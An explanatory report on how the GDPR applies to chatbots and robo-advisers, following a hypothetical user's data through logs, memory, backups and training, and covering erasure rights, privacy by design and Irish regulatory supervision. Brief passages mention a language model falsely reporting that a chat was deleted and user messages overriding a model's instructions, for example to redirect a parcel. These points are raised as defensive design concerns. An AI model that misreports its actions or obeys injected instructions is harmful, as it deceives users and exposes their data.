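# GDPR obligations of chatbots and robo-advisers: privacy by design and the right to erasure in practice

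## What the GDPR requires and where chatbots and robo-advisers hold personal data

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) is the EU's general law on personal data and has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds organisations established in the EU, as well as firms elsewhere that offer goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It therefore covers both a German bank and a Californian company that offers a free chatbot to users in France.

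Chatbots are programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. Robo-advisers are online services that use algorithms to recommend or manage investments, starting from a client's answers to a questionnaire. Both collect detailed personal information, some of it requested and some volunteered. Article 25 of the GDPR requires firms to build data protection into these services from the start (privacy by design), and Article 17 gives users a right to have their data erased on certain grounds. To meet either obligation properly, a firm must know where the data are and who is responsible for them.

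Amendments to the GDPR are under discussion. The member states' governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations between the EU institutions were still to come.

### Where one user's data go

Suppose a user called Ines asks an online shop's chatbot which running shoes to buy and mentions that she has multiple sclerosis. The same week, she opens an account with her bank's robo-adviser and enters an income of €42,000 a year.

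Both facts are personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A customer number or online identifier that leads back to her is enough, even if the shop does not know her name.

The shop, like most shops, has no language model of its own and rents one from an AI laboratory. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) describes the usual route of a message in that arrangement. Isabel Barbera, an outside expert, completed the report at the Croatian authority's request for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators agree on common guidance. When Ines types into the chat window, her text goes through a programming interface to the laboratory's servers, which run the model and send back its reply. The laboratory, a company she may never have heard of, therefore receives what she wrote about her illness.

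Copies now begin to accumulate. The shop may store what she and the chatbot wrote in a conversation log. The supplier may also log the question and answer to find errors and weak replies. Employees or contractors of either firm may read some of these logs to judge quality, and their notes create another record. If the chatbot can call outside services, such as a search engine or a booking system, it may send them parts of the conversation, and the EDPB report warns that such calls can transmit more data than the task needs.

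Some chatbots also save facts about the user in a memory that carries over from one conversation to the next. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory entries that came from it, such as an entry about multiple sclerosis. The report recommends that users be able to edit and delete what the system has stored, and that firms set retention periods and delete sensitive data automatically.

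Backups also hold personal data. Article 32 of the GDPR requires firms, where appropriate to the risk, to be able to restore access to personal data after a technical failure, and in practice they keep copies for this purpose. Data deleted from the live database remains in older copies until the firm overwrites or purges them.

Finally, the supplier may add Ines's conversation to a training set for a later version of the model, often after filtering and anonymising it. Answering her does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in earlier training. But a model trained on her conversation can memorise pieces of it and may reproduce them in its answers to other people. Whether the weights are then themselves personal data is disputed.

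The robo-adviser's records are more structured. Ines enters her income, savings, debts, the number of years she wants to invest and how she would react to a loss. Software turns her answers into an investor profile, typically with a risk category, and chooses a portfolio to match. The GDPR calls this profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including her economic situation and health. The risk category is also personal data because it relates to Ines, even though she didn't enter it herself. The bank also holds identity documents, a history of its recommendations and the orders it has sent to a broker or custodian. As with the chatbot, there are backups, and there is a training set if the bank uses clients' answers to improve its scoring model.

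An engineer can look up Ines's investor profile by account number, but nobody may know to look for the mention of her illness in the middle of a sentence about shoes.

### Controller and processor

The GDPR divides responsibility between two main roles. A controller is the organisation that decides, alone or with others, why and how to use personal data. A processor handles personal data on the controller's behalf.

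Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), whether a firm is a controller or a processor depends on what it actually does, whatever the contract calls it. A company can be a controller without having access to the data. A processor may decide practical details, but the controller must decide the essential means. *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers*, by the French regulator CNIL, lists the type of data and how long the processing lasts among these means.

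For Ines's two services this gives the following allocation.

| Arrangement | Controller | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| Shop or bank rents a model, and the laboratory only generates answers on instructions | Shop or bank | Laboratory |
| Same, but the laboratory also keeps conversations to train its own models | Shop or bank for customer service; laboratory for the training, perhaps jointly | Laboratory, for the answers only |
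| Bank downloads a model and runs it on its own servers | Bank | None, or a hosting firm if it uses one |
| Ines uses the laboratory's own chatbot directly | Laboratory | Any firm that hosts data for it |

The second row is the difficult case and may be the common one. According to the EDPB report, most suppliers of rented models keep data for their own purposes, and joint control may describe the relationship better. The Board's guidelines set a fairly demanding test for joint control. Both parties must take part in determining the purposes and means, through a common decision or complementary ones, and an important sign is that the processing could not happen without both of them. Answering customers probably meets this test more easily than a later training run that the shop did not request. Article 26 requires joint controllers to divide their duties openly, but Ines may exercise her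 rights against either firm.

When a bank pays a developer to build a chatbot, the developer is a processor if the bank specifies both the purpose and the techniques. If the bank only names a goal and the developer designs the system, the developer is the controller for that work, according to the CNIL's *AI system development*.

Article 28 requires a processor to work under a binding contract and prescribes much of its content. The laboratory may use the data only on the shop's documented instructions. It must bind the people who handle the data to confidentiality, including any staff who review conversations, and it may bring in another processor only with the shop's written authorisation. It must help the shop respond when Ines exercises her rights. When the service ends, it must delete or return the data, as the shop chooses, and delete existing copies unless a law requires it to store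 them. If the laboratory goes beyond its instructions and uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use under Article 28(10).

### When a firm may use the data at all

Article 5 sets out the principles behind the GDPR's other rules. A controller must use personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. It must collect them for specified purposes and not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. It may hold only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for those purposes (data minimisation), and it must keep them accurate. It may keep them in identifiable form only as long as the purposes require (storage limitation), and it must protect them against unauthorised access and loss. It must also be able to demonstrate that it complies with these principles (accountability).

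The rule on purposes restricts the shop or laboratory if it wants to train a model on Ines's conversations about shoes. Unless she consents or a law provides for the new use, Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, whether the data include health data, the possible consequences for her, and any safeguards, such as encryption.

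Every use also needs a legal basis from Article 6. There are six, of which four matter for these services.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The controller must be able to prove that Ines consented, and she may withdraw her consent at any time, as easily as she gave it. Withdrawal does not make the earlier use of her data unlawful. If a firm makes its service conditional on consent to data use that the service does not need, that counts heavily against the consent being freely given.

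The second basis is a contract with the person, or steps she has requested before entering into one. A robo-adviser needs to know Ines's income to match a portfolio to her finances, so this basis fits well. It is hard to use this basis for training a new product on her answers, because it covers only what is necessary for the contract.

The third is a legal obligation, which must come from EU or national law. One example is a rule that requires an investment firm to keep certain client records. A promise in the firm's own terms of service does not qualify.

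The fourth basis, legitimate interest, requires the controller to have a real interest, to need the data for it, and to check that the person's interests and rights do not override it. The CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* gives a chatbot that assists users as an example of such an interest. The CNIL notes that commercial interests can also qualify, citing the EU Court of Justice's judgment of 4 October 2024 in the *Tennisbond* case. The interest must be precise, and the controller must tell people what it is.

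For Ines's income, one of these is enough. Data about her illness need more, because health data belong to the special categories of Article 9. The other categories are genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, data on sex life or sexual orientation, and anything that reveals a person's race or ethnic origin, politics, religion, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. Article 9 prohibits the use of all these data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The obvious exception for a chatbot is explicit consent to a specified purpose. Another covers medical diagnosis and care under the responsibility of a professional bound to secrecy, but a shoe shop cannot use it. The exceptions do not include an ordinary contract with a customer or a legitimate interest.

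Information is health data if it reveals something about a person's health, regardless of the type of business that receives it. A shop whose chatbot accepts free text will therefore eventually receive special category data, even if it does not intend to. Obtaining explicit consent for a remark the shop did not ask for is difficult, and Article 9 contains no special rule for this situation.

Robo-advisers must also comply with Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision relies on contract or consent, the client can at least demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 22 may well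 not cover a portfolio suggestion that a client is free to ignore, but it is more likely to cover an automatic refusal to take someone on as a client.

### Article 17: the right to erasure

Ines now wants both firms to erase what they hold. Under Article 17(1) the controller must erase her personal data "without undue delay" if any one of six grounds applies:

- (a) the controller no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or otherwise used them;
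- (b) she withdraws the consent on which the use rests, and there is no other legal ground for it;
- (c) she objects to the use under Article 21(1) and no overriding legitimate grounds exist, or she objects to direct marketing, in which case there is nothing to weigh;
- (d) the controller has used the data unlawfully;
- (e) EU or national law obliges the controller to erase them;
- (f) the controller collected the data in connection with offering an online service directly to a child, as Article 8(1) describes.

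Which ground for erasure she can use depends largely on the legal basis for holding the data. If the shop relied on her explicit consent to use the remark about her illness, she can withdraw that consent and ground (b) applies. If the shop had no valid exception under Article 9, it used the remark unlawfully and ground (d) applies. The robo-adviser holds her income data under a contract, so she will struggle to find a ground while her account is open. After she closes it, she can argue that the data are no longer necessary.

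Paragraph 2 covers data that the controller has made public. If the controller must erase the data, it must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers using them that the data subject has asked for any links to, or copies of, the data to be erased. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. For example, if the shop published her question in a public help forum and other sites copied it, the shop would have to try to tell those sites about her request.

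Paragraph 3 lists the exceptions. The right does not apply to the extent that the use of the data is necessary:

- (a) for the exercise of freedom of expression and information;
- (b) for complying with a legal obligation under EU or national law, or for a task in the public interest or in the exercise of official authority;
- (c) for reasons of public interest in the area of public health;
- (d) for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research or statistics, in so far as erasure would probably make those aims impossible or seriously impair them;
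- (e) for establishing, exercising or defending legal claims.

The five exceptions to the right to erasure in Article 17(3) apply only to the extent that the processing is necessary. A bank that must by law keep a record of its advice can refuse to erase that record, but this does not entitle it to keep the rest of the customer's file. National law can restrict the right further within the limits of Article 23. Ireland has done so in section 60 of its Data Protection Act 2018, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*.

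Two features of the wording of Article 17 matter a good deal for AI systems. First, technical difficulty is not among the exceptions to the right to erasure, and paragraph 1 does not mention technology or cost as paragraph 2 does. Second, the GDPR does not define erasure. Its definition of processing includes "erasure or destruction", so it is arguable whether a firm must physically destroy the data or can do something less.

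Under Article 12(3), the controller must tell Ines what it has done about her request without undue delay, and at the latest one month after receiving it. It may take two further months if the complexity and number of requests make that necessary, but it must tell her so and explain why within the first month. If it refuses her request, it must give its reasons within one month and tell her that she can complain to a regulator and go to court. She pays nothing unless the controller can show that her requests are manifestly unfounded or excessive.

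A controller may ask for more information if it reasonably doubts the identity of the person making a request. Confirming identity can be difficult with chatbots that need no account. Under Article 11, a controller that can show it is unable to identify the person in its logs need not act on the request, unless the person supplies something that makes identification possible, such as a session number.

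If only the shop erased Ines's data, the supplier would still have its copy. Article 19 therefore requires the shop, as controller, to notify every recipient to whom it disclosed the data of the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and to tell Ines who the recipients are if she asks. Recipients include processors, and a laboratory acting as processor must follow the shop's instruction to delete. If the laboratory has become a controller for its own training, Article 19 requires only that the shop inform it, so Ines may have to send it a separate request.

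### Correction, objection and restriction

Users often need a remedy other than erasure. If the bank has recorded Ines's income as €24,000 instead of €42,000, she can demand rectification under Article 16, and the bank must correct the figure and keep the account running.

Article 21 lets people object to a use of their data when the controller relies on legitimate interest or a public task. Ines could object to the laboratory's training on her conversations for reasons relating to her particular situation. The laboratory would then have to stop unless it showed compelling grounds that override her interests, or needed the data for legal claims.

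Article 18 lets a client restrict the use of her data without having them deleted. If she disputes the facts behind her risk category, the bank may keep storing the data while it checks the facts, but with few exceptions it may do nothing else with them unless she consents. A client who wants to sue over bad advice can also use Article 18 to make the bank keep records that it would otherwise delete.

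### Design, impact assessments and enforcement

Article 25 requires controllers to take technical and organisational measures to implement the data protection principles, both when they plan a service and while they run it. In choosing these measures, they must consider the state of the art, the cost and the risks. By default, they may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose, which limits how much they collect, what they do with it, how long they store it and who can access it.

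Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before any planned use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people. Two of the cases in which the GDPR always requires one are relevant to robo-advisers and chatbots. The first is systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This will include some robo-advisers. The second is large-scale use of special category data, as in a popular health chatbot. National regulators publish lists of further cases.

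The assessment must describe the planned processing and its purposes, examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. If it shows that the processing would pose a high risk without measures to reduce it, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before starting. The regulator then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and may extend this by six weeks if the case is complex.

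Each member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent regulator that can investigate, order changes and ban processing. For a firm that operates across borders, Article 56 makes the authority in the country of its main establishment the lead authority. The main establishment is normally the firm's central administration in the EU. If the laboratory's main establishment is in Dublin, the Irish authority leads, but Ines can still complain to the authority where she lives.

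The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to raise a reasoned objection. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the EDPB decides the dispute by a two-thirds majority, normally within one month. Its decision binds all the authorities involved. In urgent cases another authority can act alone, but only on its own territory and for at most three months. A foreign company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so it may have to deal with each national regulator separately.

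The GDPR sets maximum fines in two tiers. Breaches of Articles 25 and 35, among others, carry a maximum of €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4 per cent, again whichever is higher, for breaches of the principles, the rules on legal bases and special category data, and the rights in Articles 12 to 22, including erasure. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €40 million for designing a service badly and up to €80 million for failing to erase data. A badly designed service will often breach the principles in Article 5 as well, which puts it in the higher tier.

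## Designing a chatbot for data protection, and Ireland's checks before launch

A firm can breach Article 25 without leaking any records, because the article covers how firms build and configure their services. It requires the controller to weigh several factors and choose its own measures, and it lists no required features. The same wording therefore applies to a hospital database and a shoe shop's chatbot.

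### Article 25, element by element

Pseudonymisation is the only measure that paragraph 1 names as an example. It means replacing names and other identifiers with codes and keeping the key separately. The main guide to the rest is the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020).

The controller must take account of the state of the art, meaning the technology that firms can currently get on the market. As that technology improves, a measure that was good enough at launch may later fall short. For a 2025 report to the Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, Isabel Barbera and Murielle Popa-Fabre interviewed developers, regulators, start-ups and others. Few of the organisations made even partial use of two well-known privacy techniques, synthetic data and differential privacy, according to PPC Land's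 *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026). Differential privacy adds statistical noise so that no single person's record noticeably changes a result. A regulator would probably not fault a shop for lacking these techniques, but it could more easily fault one for having no deletion schedule, which needs no new technology.

Cost includes staff time as well as money. A controller may choose the cheaper of two measures if both work, but the European Data Protection Board does not accept inability to pay as an excuse for breaking the GDPR.

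The controller must also consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and how likely and serious the risks are to people such as Ines. One such risk is that a colleague learns of her illness. A chatbot that only gives opening hours needs less protection than one that can open customer accounts, and either may need more as its audience grows.

The obligation begins at the planning stage, and decisions made then can be hard to reverse. If the developers store conversations without any identifier, nobody can later find the ones that belong to Ines. If they write her full name into every log line, removing it means rebuilding the logging system. After launch, the shop has to review the chatbot's data protection whenever something changes, for instance when the laboratory adds a feature to the model. The obligation also applies to systems that predate the GDPR.

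The measures must also be effective, which the Board treats as central to the article. No particular measure is compulsory, but any the controller chooses must work for the service in question, and the controller must be able to demonstrate that they do. The Board suggests using indicators to show this, either numbers, such as error rates or the time the firm takes to answer people's requests, or expert assessments.

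Paragraph 2 limits the controller to necessary data by default and, unlike paragraph 1, does not mention cost or the state of the art. It also prohibits making data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned intervenes. If a chatbot can turn a conversation into a public web link, Ines must therefore create the link herself. A box that the shop has ticked for her would not be enough.

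Suppliers set many defaults. Under the Board's guidelines, a controller that buys ready-made software should assess its risks and switch off functions that have no legal basis or do not fit the purpose. If the laboratory's product keeps conversations for training unless the customer objects, the shop has to find that setting. Article 25 binds only controllers, so it does not apply directly to a laboratory that acts as a processor. The Board expects controllers to choose suppliers whose products make compliance possible, though a small shop has little influence over a large laboratory.

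### Planning a customer-service chatbot

Suppose Ines's shoe shop wants a chatbot that tells customers where their orders are and books fitting appointments. The shop rents the language model and expects 1,000 conversations a day.

Rahime Belen Sağlam and Jason Nurse discussed open issues for designs like this in *Is your chatbot GDPR compliant?* (2020), before most customer chatbots ran on large language models. They were concerned that conversational agents were gaining access to more and more identifying and intimate details about users. Barbera's 2025 report for the EDPB applies a risk management method to three examples. PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy Risks and Measures in Large Language Models (LLMs) in AI* (2025) lists these as a chatbot for customers' questions, a system for monitoring students and a travel assistant. Barbera's report is not binding, as the law firm Morais Leitão points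 out, but it recommends impact assessments, audits, incident plans and an up-to-date risk register.

The shop could start its register with a diagram of everywhere a message goes, noting at each point what could go wrong, how likely it is and how badly it would affect a customer. PPC Land reports that several of the firms Barbera and Popa-Fabre interviewed went straight to countermeasures without estimating likelihood or severity, and that several treated data protection as the same thing as IT security. Security alone would not be enough for the shop, which could encrypt its conversation log perfectly and still keep it for far too long.

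### What the chatbot asks for and what it tells the customer

To find an order, the chatbot needs the order number and some proof that the person asking placed it. To book a fitting, it needs a branch, a time and a way to send the confirmation, but not a date of birth or a reason for the visit. If Ines has logged in, the shop knows who she is, so the chatbot doesn't need to ask for her name. When a question has only a few possible answers, such as which branch to visit, buttons are safer than a text box because customers can't use them to add unnecessary personal details, such as their medical history.

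Asking customers for less information can make impersonation easier. If an order number and a postcode are enough, a former partner who finds the parcel label can see what Ines bought. A one-time code sent to the email address on the order would prevent this without collecting anything new, although some customers will give up at the extra step. The shop still needs a text box for whatever the buttons can't cover, so people will keep typing things it did not ask for.

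Article 13 of the GDPR requires the shop to inform customers when it collects their data. A link at the bottom of the website is a weak way to do this. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has told firms not to rely on notices that are hard to find, and that explaining the processing afterwards cannot make up for failing to explain it beforehand (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). The shop could put four sentences above the text box: "You are chatting with an automated assistant. An outside company's language model processes what you write. We delete chats after 30 days and do not train AI on them. Please leave out details about your health." A link below them would lead to the full notice, which must also cover matters such as the legal basis and the right to complain.

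The last of these sentences deals with special category data that customers volunteer. The CNIL's 2021 advice on chatbots recommends such a warning, together with a system that deletes sensitive data immediately or at regular intervals when there is no need to keep them. Many customers won't read the warning, and Ines may get worse advice if she obeys it, because multiple sclerosis can affect balance and gait and so may bear on which shoe suits her.

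### Masking names and looking up facts

Ines types that she is Ines Moreau, that order 48213 has not arrived and that the courier should ring her mobile number. Before the text leaves the shop's server, a program searches it for personal details. Simple rules can find phone numbers, email addresses and order numbers because these follow regular patterns, but the shop needs software trained to recognise names and postal addresses, which have no regular pattern. The program replaces each detail with a placeholder such as NAME_1 or ORDER_1 and records the pairs in a table on the shop's server. The laboratory receives only the masked text. The program then puts the real values back into the model's reply before Ines sees it.

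This is pseudonymisation. The masked text is still personal data for the shop, because the shop has the table. Deleting the table at the end of each chat would leave only placeholders in the log, which would make the log much less useful to a thief.

The weakness of masking is that the software can miss names. If it finds 95 names out of 100 and each conversation contains one name, 50 names a day still reach the laboratory, or 1,500 in a month. Masking names also doesn't remove descriptions that identify someone without naming her, such as the woman with multiple sclerosis who won last month's half-marathon in Dijon. The software can also mask words that aren't names. Brooks is both a surname and a brand of running shoe, and a chatbot that receives NAME_2 instead of the brand can't say much about the shoe. The shop could mask health terms as well, but then the model wouldn't receive the health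 detail that Ines mentioned for a reason.

The chatbot also has to find out where the parcel is. The shop should keep that information in its order database and fetch it when someone asks. The model produces a short structured request for the status of ORDER_1. The shop's software replaces the placeholder, checks that the order belongs to the person in the chat and returns the status and the expected delivery date. The database may hold forty items about the order, but the model receives only the two it needs. Ordinary software has to check ownership, because a user's messages may override an instruction given to a language model.

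Training a model on customer records or old conversations instead gives worse answers and creates more risk. The order status would be out of date by the next day. The model could also memorise its training data, especially text that appears often. PPC Land reports that in research cited by Barbera and Popa-Fabre, a model reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in its training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A loyal customer whose address recurs in many conversations would therefore be at greater risk. If the facts stay in the database, the shop can correct Ines's address in one field and erase it by deleting a row.

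Looking facts up also has drawbacks. Each reply takes longer, and the chatbot cannot answer questions about orders when the database is down. It does not improve by itself from past chats, so employees must write new help articles when customers start asking about something new. Whatever the software fetches becomes part of the text sent to the laboratory and may be kept in its logs. A mistake in the ownership check would show one customer another's order.

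### Memory and retention

Within one conversation, the model needs the earlier messages to work out what a phrase like "the other pair" refers to. Memory that lasts from one conversation to the next is a separate function that order tracking and bookings don't need, so under Article 25(2) it should be off unless the customer turns it on.

Ines then has to repeat her shoe size each time she asks for advice. The shop could let her save her size and preferred branch in two account fields, which she can see and change. This gives her most of the convenience of a free-text memory, which might also record her illness. Anyone who uses her account on a shared tablet can still see the two fields.

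The longer the shop keeps its conversation log, the more harm a data theft can do. At 1,000 conversations a day, a shop that deletes them after 30 days holds 30,000 at any time. If it keeps them for two years, it holds 730,000, about 24 times as many. If one conversation in a hundred mentions an illness, a thief who copies the whole log would get 300 such conversations in the first case and 7,300 in the second.

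Backups extend the time a conversation is kept. If the shop makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 35 days, a conversation deleted from the log on day 30 remains in a backup until about day 65. The notice above the text box should then mention the backups, since the 30-day limit applies only to the live system.

Short retention causes problems when a customer complains on day 45 about something the chatbot told her on day 1. The shop can copy a conversation into a complaint file with its own retention period when a dispute begins, but not if the conversation has already been deleted. It also can't compare this December's questions with last December's unless it keeps monthly counts by topic, which need no names. Engineers will most miss the raw examples of rare failures. They could keep a small sample with identifying details removed by hand, but this takes time, and the person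 doing it may overlook some details.

### The supplier's copy and the delete command

The shop's 30-day limit achieves little if the laboratory keeps the same text for longer, and retention periods vary between suppliers. The contract under Article 28 should therefore set a retention period for the laboratory's logs. It should also prohibit training on the shop's conversations, state when the laboratory's staff may read them, and give the shop a way to delete a single conversation by its number. The shop will also want advance warning of new features so that it can check their default settings.

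Such terms may cost extra, or the laboratory may not offer them to small customers. A supplier that keeps no logs will find it harder to trace faults or notice misuse. The shop cannot inspect the laboratory's servers, so it has to rely on audit reports and the contract. The laboratory may still have to keep data if a law requires it.

Finally, Ines should be able to type a request to delete the conversation. Software with fixed rules should handle this request instead of the language model, which might reply that the chat is gone without having deleted anything. The software has to recognise the command, ask her to confirm and send the instruction to every place that holds a copy. This works only if all the systems use the same number for each conversation, so the developers must plan for deletion before they write the logging code.

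| Store | What deletion involves | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's conversation log | Removal by conversation number | Monthly counts by topic |
| Saved preferences and search index | Removal by account number, then a rebuild of the index | Old results in a temporary cache, until it expires |
| Employees' notes and support tickets | A search by conversation number | Notes that an employee wrote without the number |
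| Laboratory's log | An instruction through the programming interface, with a confirmation in return | Data that the laboratory must keep by law |
| Backups | Expiry after 35 days | The conversation, until then |
| Order and appointment records | None in response to this command | Records that the shop needs for the sale or for tax |

If the shop restores its systems from a backup, deleted conversations come back. The shop can keep a list of the deleted conversations' numbers and delete those conversations again after each restoration. The list is itself personal data for as long as someone can connect the numbers to customers.

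The last row will surprise people who expect "delete everything" to erase all their data, so the confirmation should say that the shop keeps the purchase record and explain why. The command is only a convenience, and Ines can still email a request under Article 17 covering everything the shop holds about her.

To show that these measures work, the shop can plant an invented conversation containing an unusual phrase, delete it, then search each data store for the phrase and record how many days the slowest one took to remove it. To test the masking software, it can count the names left unmasked in a set of invented messages. These are the kind of indicators the European Data Protection Board has in mind, and they cost little once the system exists.

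### The Council of Europe's draft guidelines

A chatbot that can take actions through other software, such as booking an appointment, raises further design questions. The Council of Europe has been drafting guidelines on these questions and on language models in general. The guidelines interpret Convention 108+, the modernised version of a 1981 data protection treaty. In 2026 Moldova became the 34th party to ratify Convention 108+, but it had not entered into force as of June, according to the Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026).

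Article 10.2 of the convention resembles Article 25 of the GDPR. It requires controllers to examine the likely effects of their processing beforehand and to design it to prevent or minimise interference with people's rights. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026), dated 12 May, adds that a risk assessment does not make processing lawful by itself. A firm may conclude from it that no countermeasure is sufficient and that it should not start the processing. Simmons & Simmons' *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026) calls the May draft "a structured warning", because many common design choices fit badly with old data protection principles.

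A revised draft of 26 August, as PPC Land describes it, supports two choices in the shop's design. Under the draft, lasting memory should be off by default unless continuity serves a specified purpose and the firm has reduced the risk appropriately. Organisations should also be able to find, correct and delete personal data in every layer of memory, including caches and vector stores (databases that let a chatbot search text by meaning).

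For systems that can take actions, the drafters want firms to separate permission to read data from permission to create, change, send or delete it. The shop's chatbot would need to read an order's status and create an appointment. It would not need permission to change a delivery address, and without that permission a malicious message could not make it redirect a parcel. The drawback is that a customer who has moved house must change the address elsewhere on the website. A person with real authority to stop an action should review it beforehand if its effects are significant or irreversible. A fitting appointment hardly needs such a review, since Ines can cancel it.

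Under the draft, the firm should also test the whole system before launch and after significant changes, including with messages designed to trick it into disclosing data. The firm should keep records from which it can reconstruct what the system did, limit access to them and delete them in time. The reasoning text that some models produce does not count as a reliable record under the draft. Keeping these records is in tension with data minimisation. For the shop, a log that records each lookup and booking by number, without the text of the conversation, would probably be enough.

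It is unclear whether the guidelines are now final. The committee's bureau was due to discuss the August text in September, and the next full meeting was set for 17 to 19 November 2026. The timetable suggested adoption at that meeting, but the agenda set no firm date for it. Until the Council of Europe confirms adoption, the August text is best treated as a draft. Adoption would not change a firm's duties much, because the text expressly creates no new rights or obligations.

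### Ireland's review of AI products

The shop's developers have to answer these design questions on their own. Many large technology companies discuss them with Ireland's Data Protection Commission before they launch a product in the EU, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The Commission reports that it dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025 (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, and the products ranged from language models to age checks and facial recognition.

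The Irish authority's AI work has grown quickly. AI accounts for a quarter of its contacts with controllers, and generative AI products make up 79 per cent of those AI contacts, deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan told a Dublin conference in May 2026 (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes this supervision as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox", separate from the authority's formal inquiries. A company presents a planned product along with documents such as its impact assessment. The authority's staff look for risks and try to influence the design before any processing starts. Most of these contacts ended in recommendations. Although the process is voluntary, the authority often makes the first approach. It started 57 per cent of its 498 supervision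 contacts with multinational technology companies in 2025, and the companies started the rest, according to *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

Transparency was the most prominent problem and came up in 72 per cent of the supervision decisions that Woollacott reports. Some companies had a reason to disclose little, since a fraudster who knows how a detection system works may be able to evade it. The other main concern was how firms use legitimate interest as the legal basis for training AI. The authority also reports improvements in data minimisation and in the protection of children.

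Etsy, an online marketplace, has a chatbot much like the shoe shop's, and the authority was concerned about its transparency and retention periods. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that Etsy then added a link in its help centre and an explicit reference to retention periods in its privacy policy. Customers can now find out how long Etsy keeps their chats, but the changes the firm lists do not include a shorter period, and a better notice does not reduce the number of conversations in the log.

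OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for its user, went through a similar review before its EU launch in July 2025. The authority read the impact assessment, asked for a technical demonstration and obtained clearer information for users, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. Meta and LinkedIn had to make larger changes to their plans to train AI on EU users' data. They had to be more transparent, use less data and better protect under-18s. The authority has neither approved their processing nor found it compliant, the law firm notes, so both companies still face some legal uncertainty.

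### The December 2026 statement on AI agents

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) published the results of several weeks of talks about AI agents that users connect to their email and messaging accounts. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several companies had planned to train their models on data taken from private messages through these agents, but have now committed not to. The DPC considers that such training does not comply with the GDPR, and it may take further action if necessary.

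People who write to the user are especially hard to protect. If Ines connects an agent to her email account, it can read what her sister wrote to her about a divorce. Her sister has not agreed to this and probably does not know the agent exists. She would not see a notice inside the chat, and she has no account with the company where she could change a setting. The design therefore has to protect her, for example by giving the agent access only to the messages a task requires. The drafters at the Council of Europe also warn against open-ended access to entire mailboxes, as PPC Land notes, and Spain's regulator made a similar point in a guide earlier in 2026.

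The authority was less absolute about health data and other special categories, which companies may not use for training unless they comply fully with the GDPR. Several companies have promised not to use such data at all, and talks with the companies are continuing. The statement does not name any company or describe how the authority will check the promises.

It also reminds people of their right to opt out of AI training and encourages them to look up each company's procedure. An opt-out helps only those who know about it and use it. If a company trains AI on personal data by default and the service would work without that training, the practice is hard to reconcile with the idea behind Article 25(2), although the company could reply that training is a separate purpose with legitimate interest as its legal basis.

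### Does supervision replace enforcement?

Privacy campaigners have long accused the Irish authority of negotiating with technology companies when it should be penalising them. Applied to AI, the objection is that recommendations are not binding, that the talks are private, and that a company whose design falls short can correct it without being penalised. Other companies also learn less from a private recommendation than from a published decision with legal reasoning that a court can review.

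The authority's figures partly support the critics. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it concluded four large-scale inquiries in 2025 and imposed fines of €530,773,000. Nearly all of this was a €530 million fine on TikTok for sending users' data to China. Only one of the three new inquiries the authority lists for the year concerns AI training, namely the use of X's user data. William Fry's *A Record Breaking Year* notes that the authority issued reprimands in the other decisions that found an infringement. Amicable settlements of cross-border complaints rose from 115 to 163.

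On the other hand, the authority imposed the largest fine of any European regulator in 2025, and its fines since May 2018 total €4.04 billion. John Magee, a data protection lawyer, told Irish Tech News that it "remains Europe's pre-eminent enforcer by some distance". That fairly describes the total, but the total is little evidence of enforcement on AI, because the 2025 fine was for data transfers.

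The better argument for supervision is its timing. Article 25 applies from when a company starts planning a service, but an inquiry usually comes after the launch, when the company may already have trained a model on the data. The companies that dropped their plans to train on private messages did so before a formal inquiry could have reached a decision. That protects Ines's sister better than a fine several years later would, if the companies keep their word.

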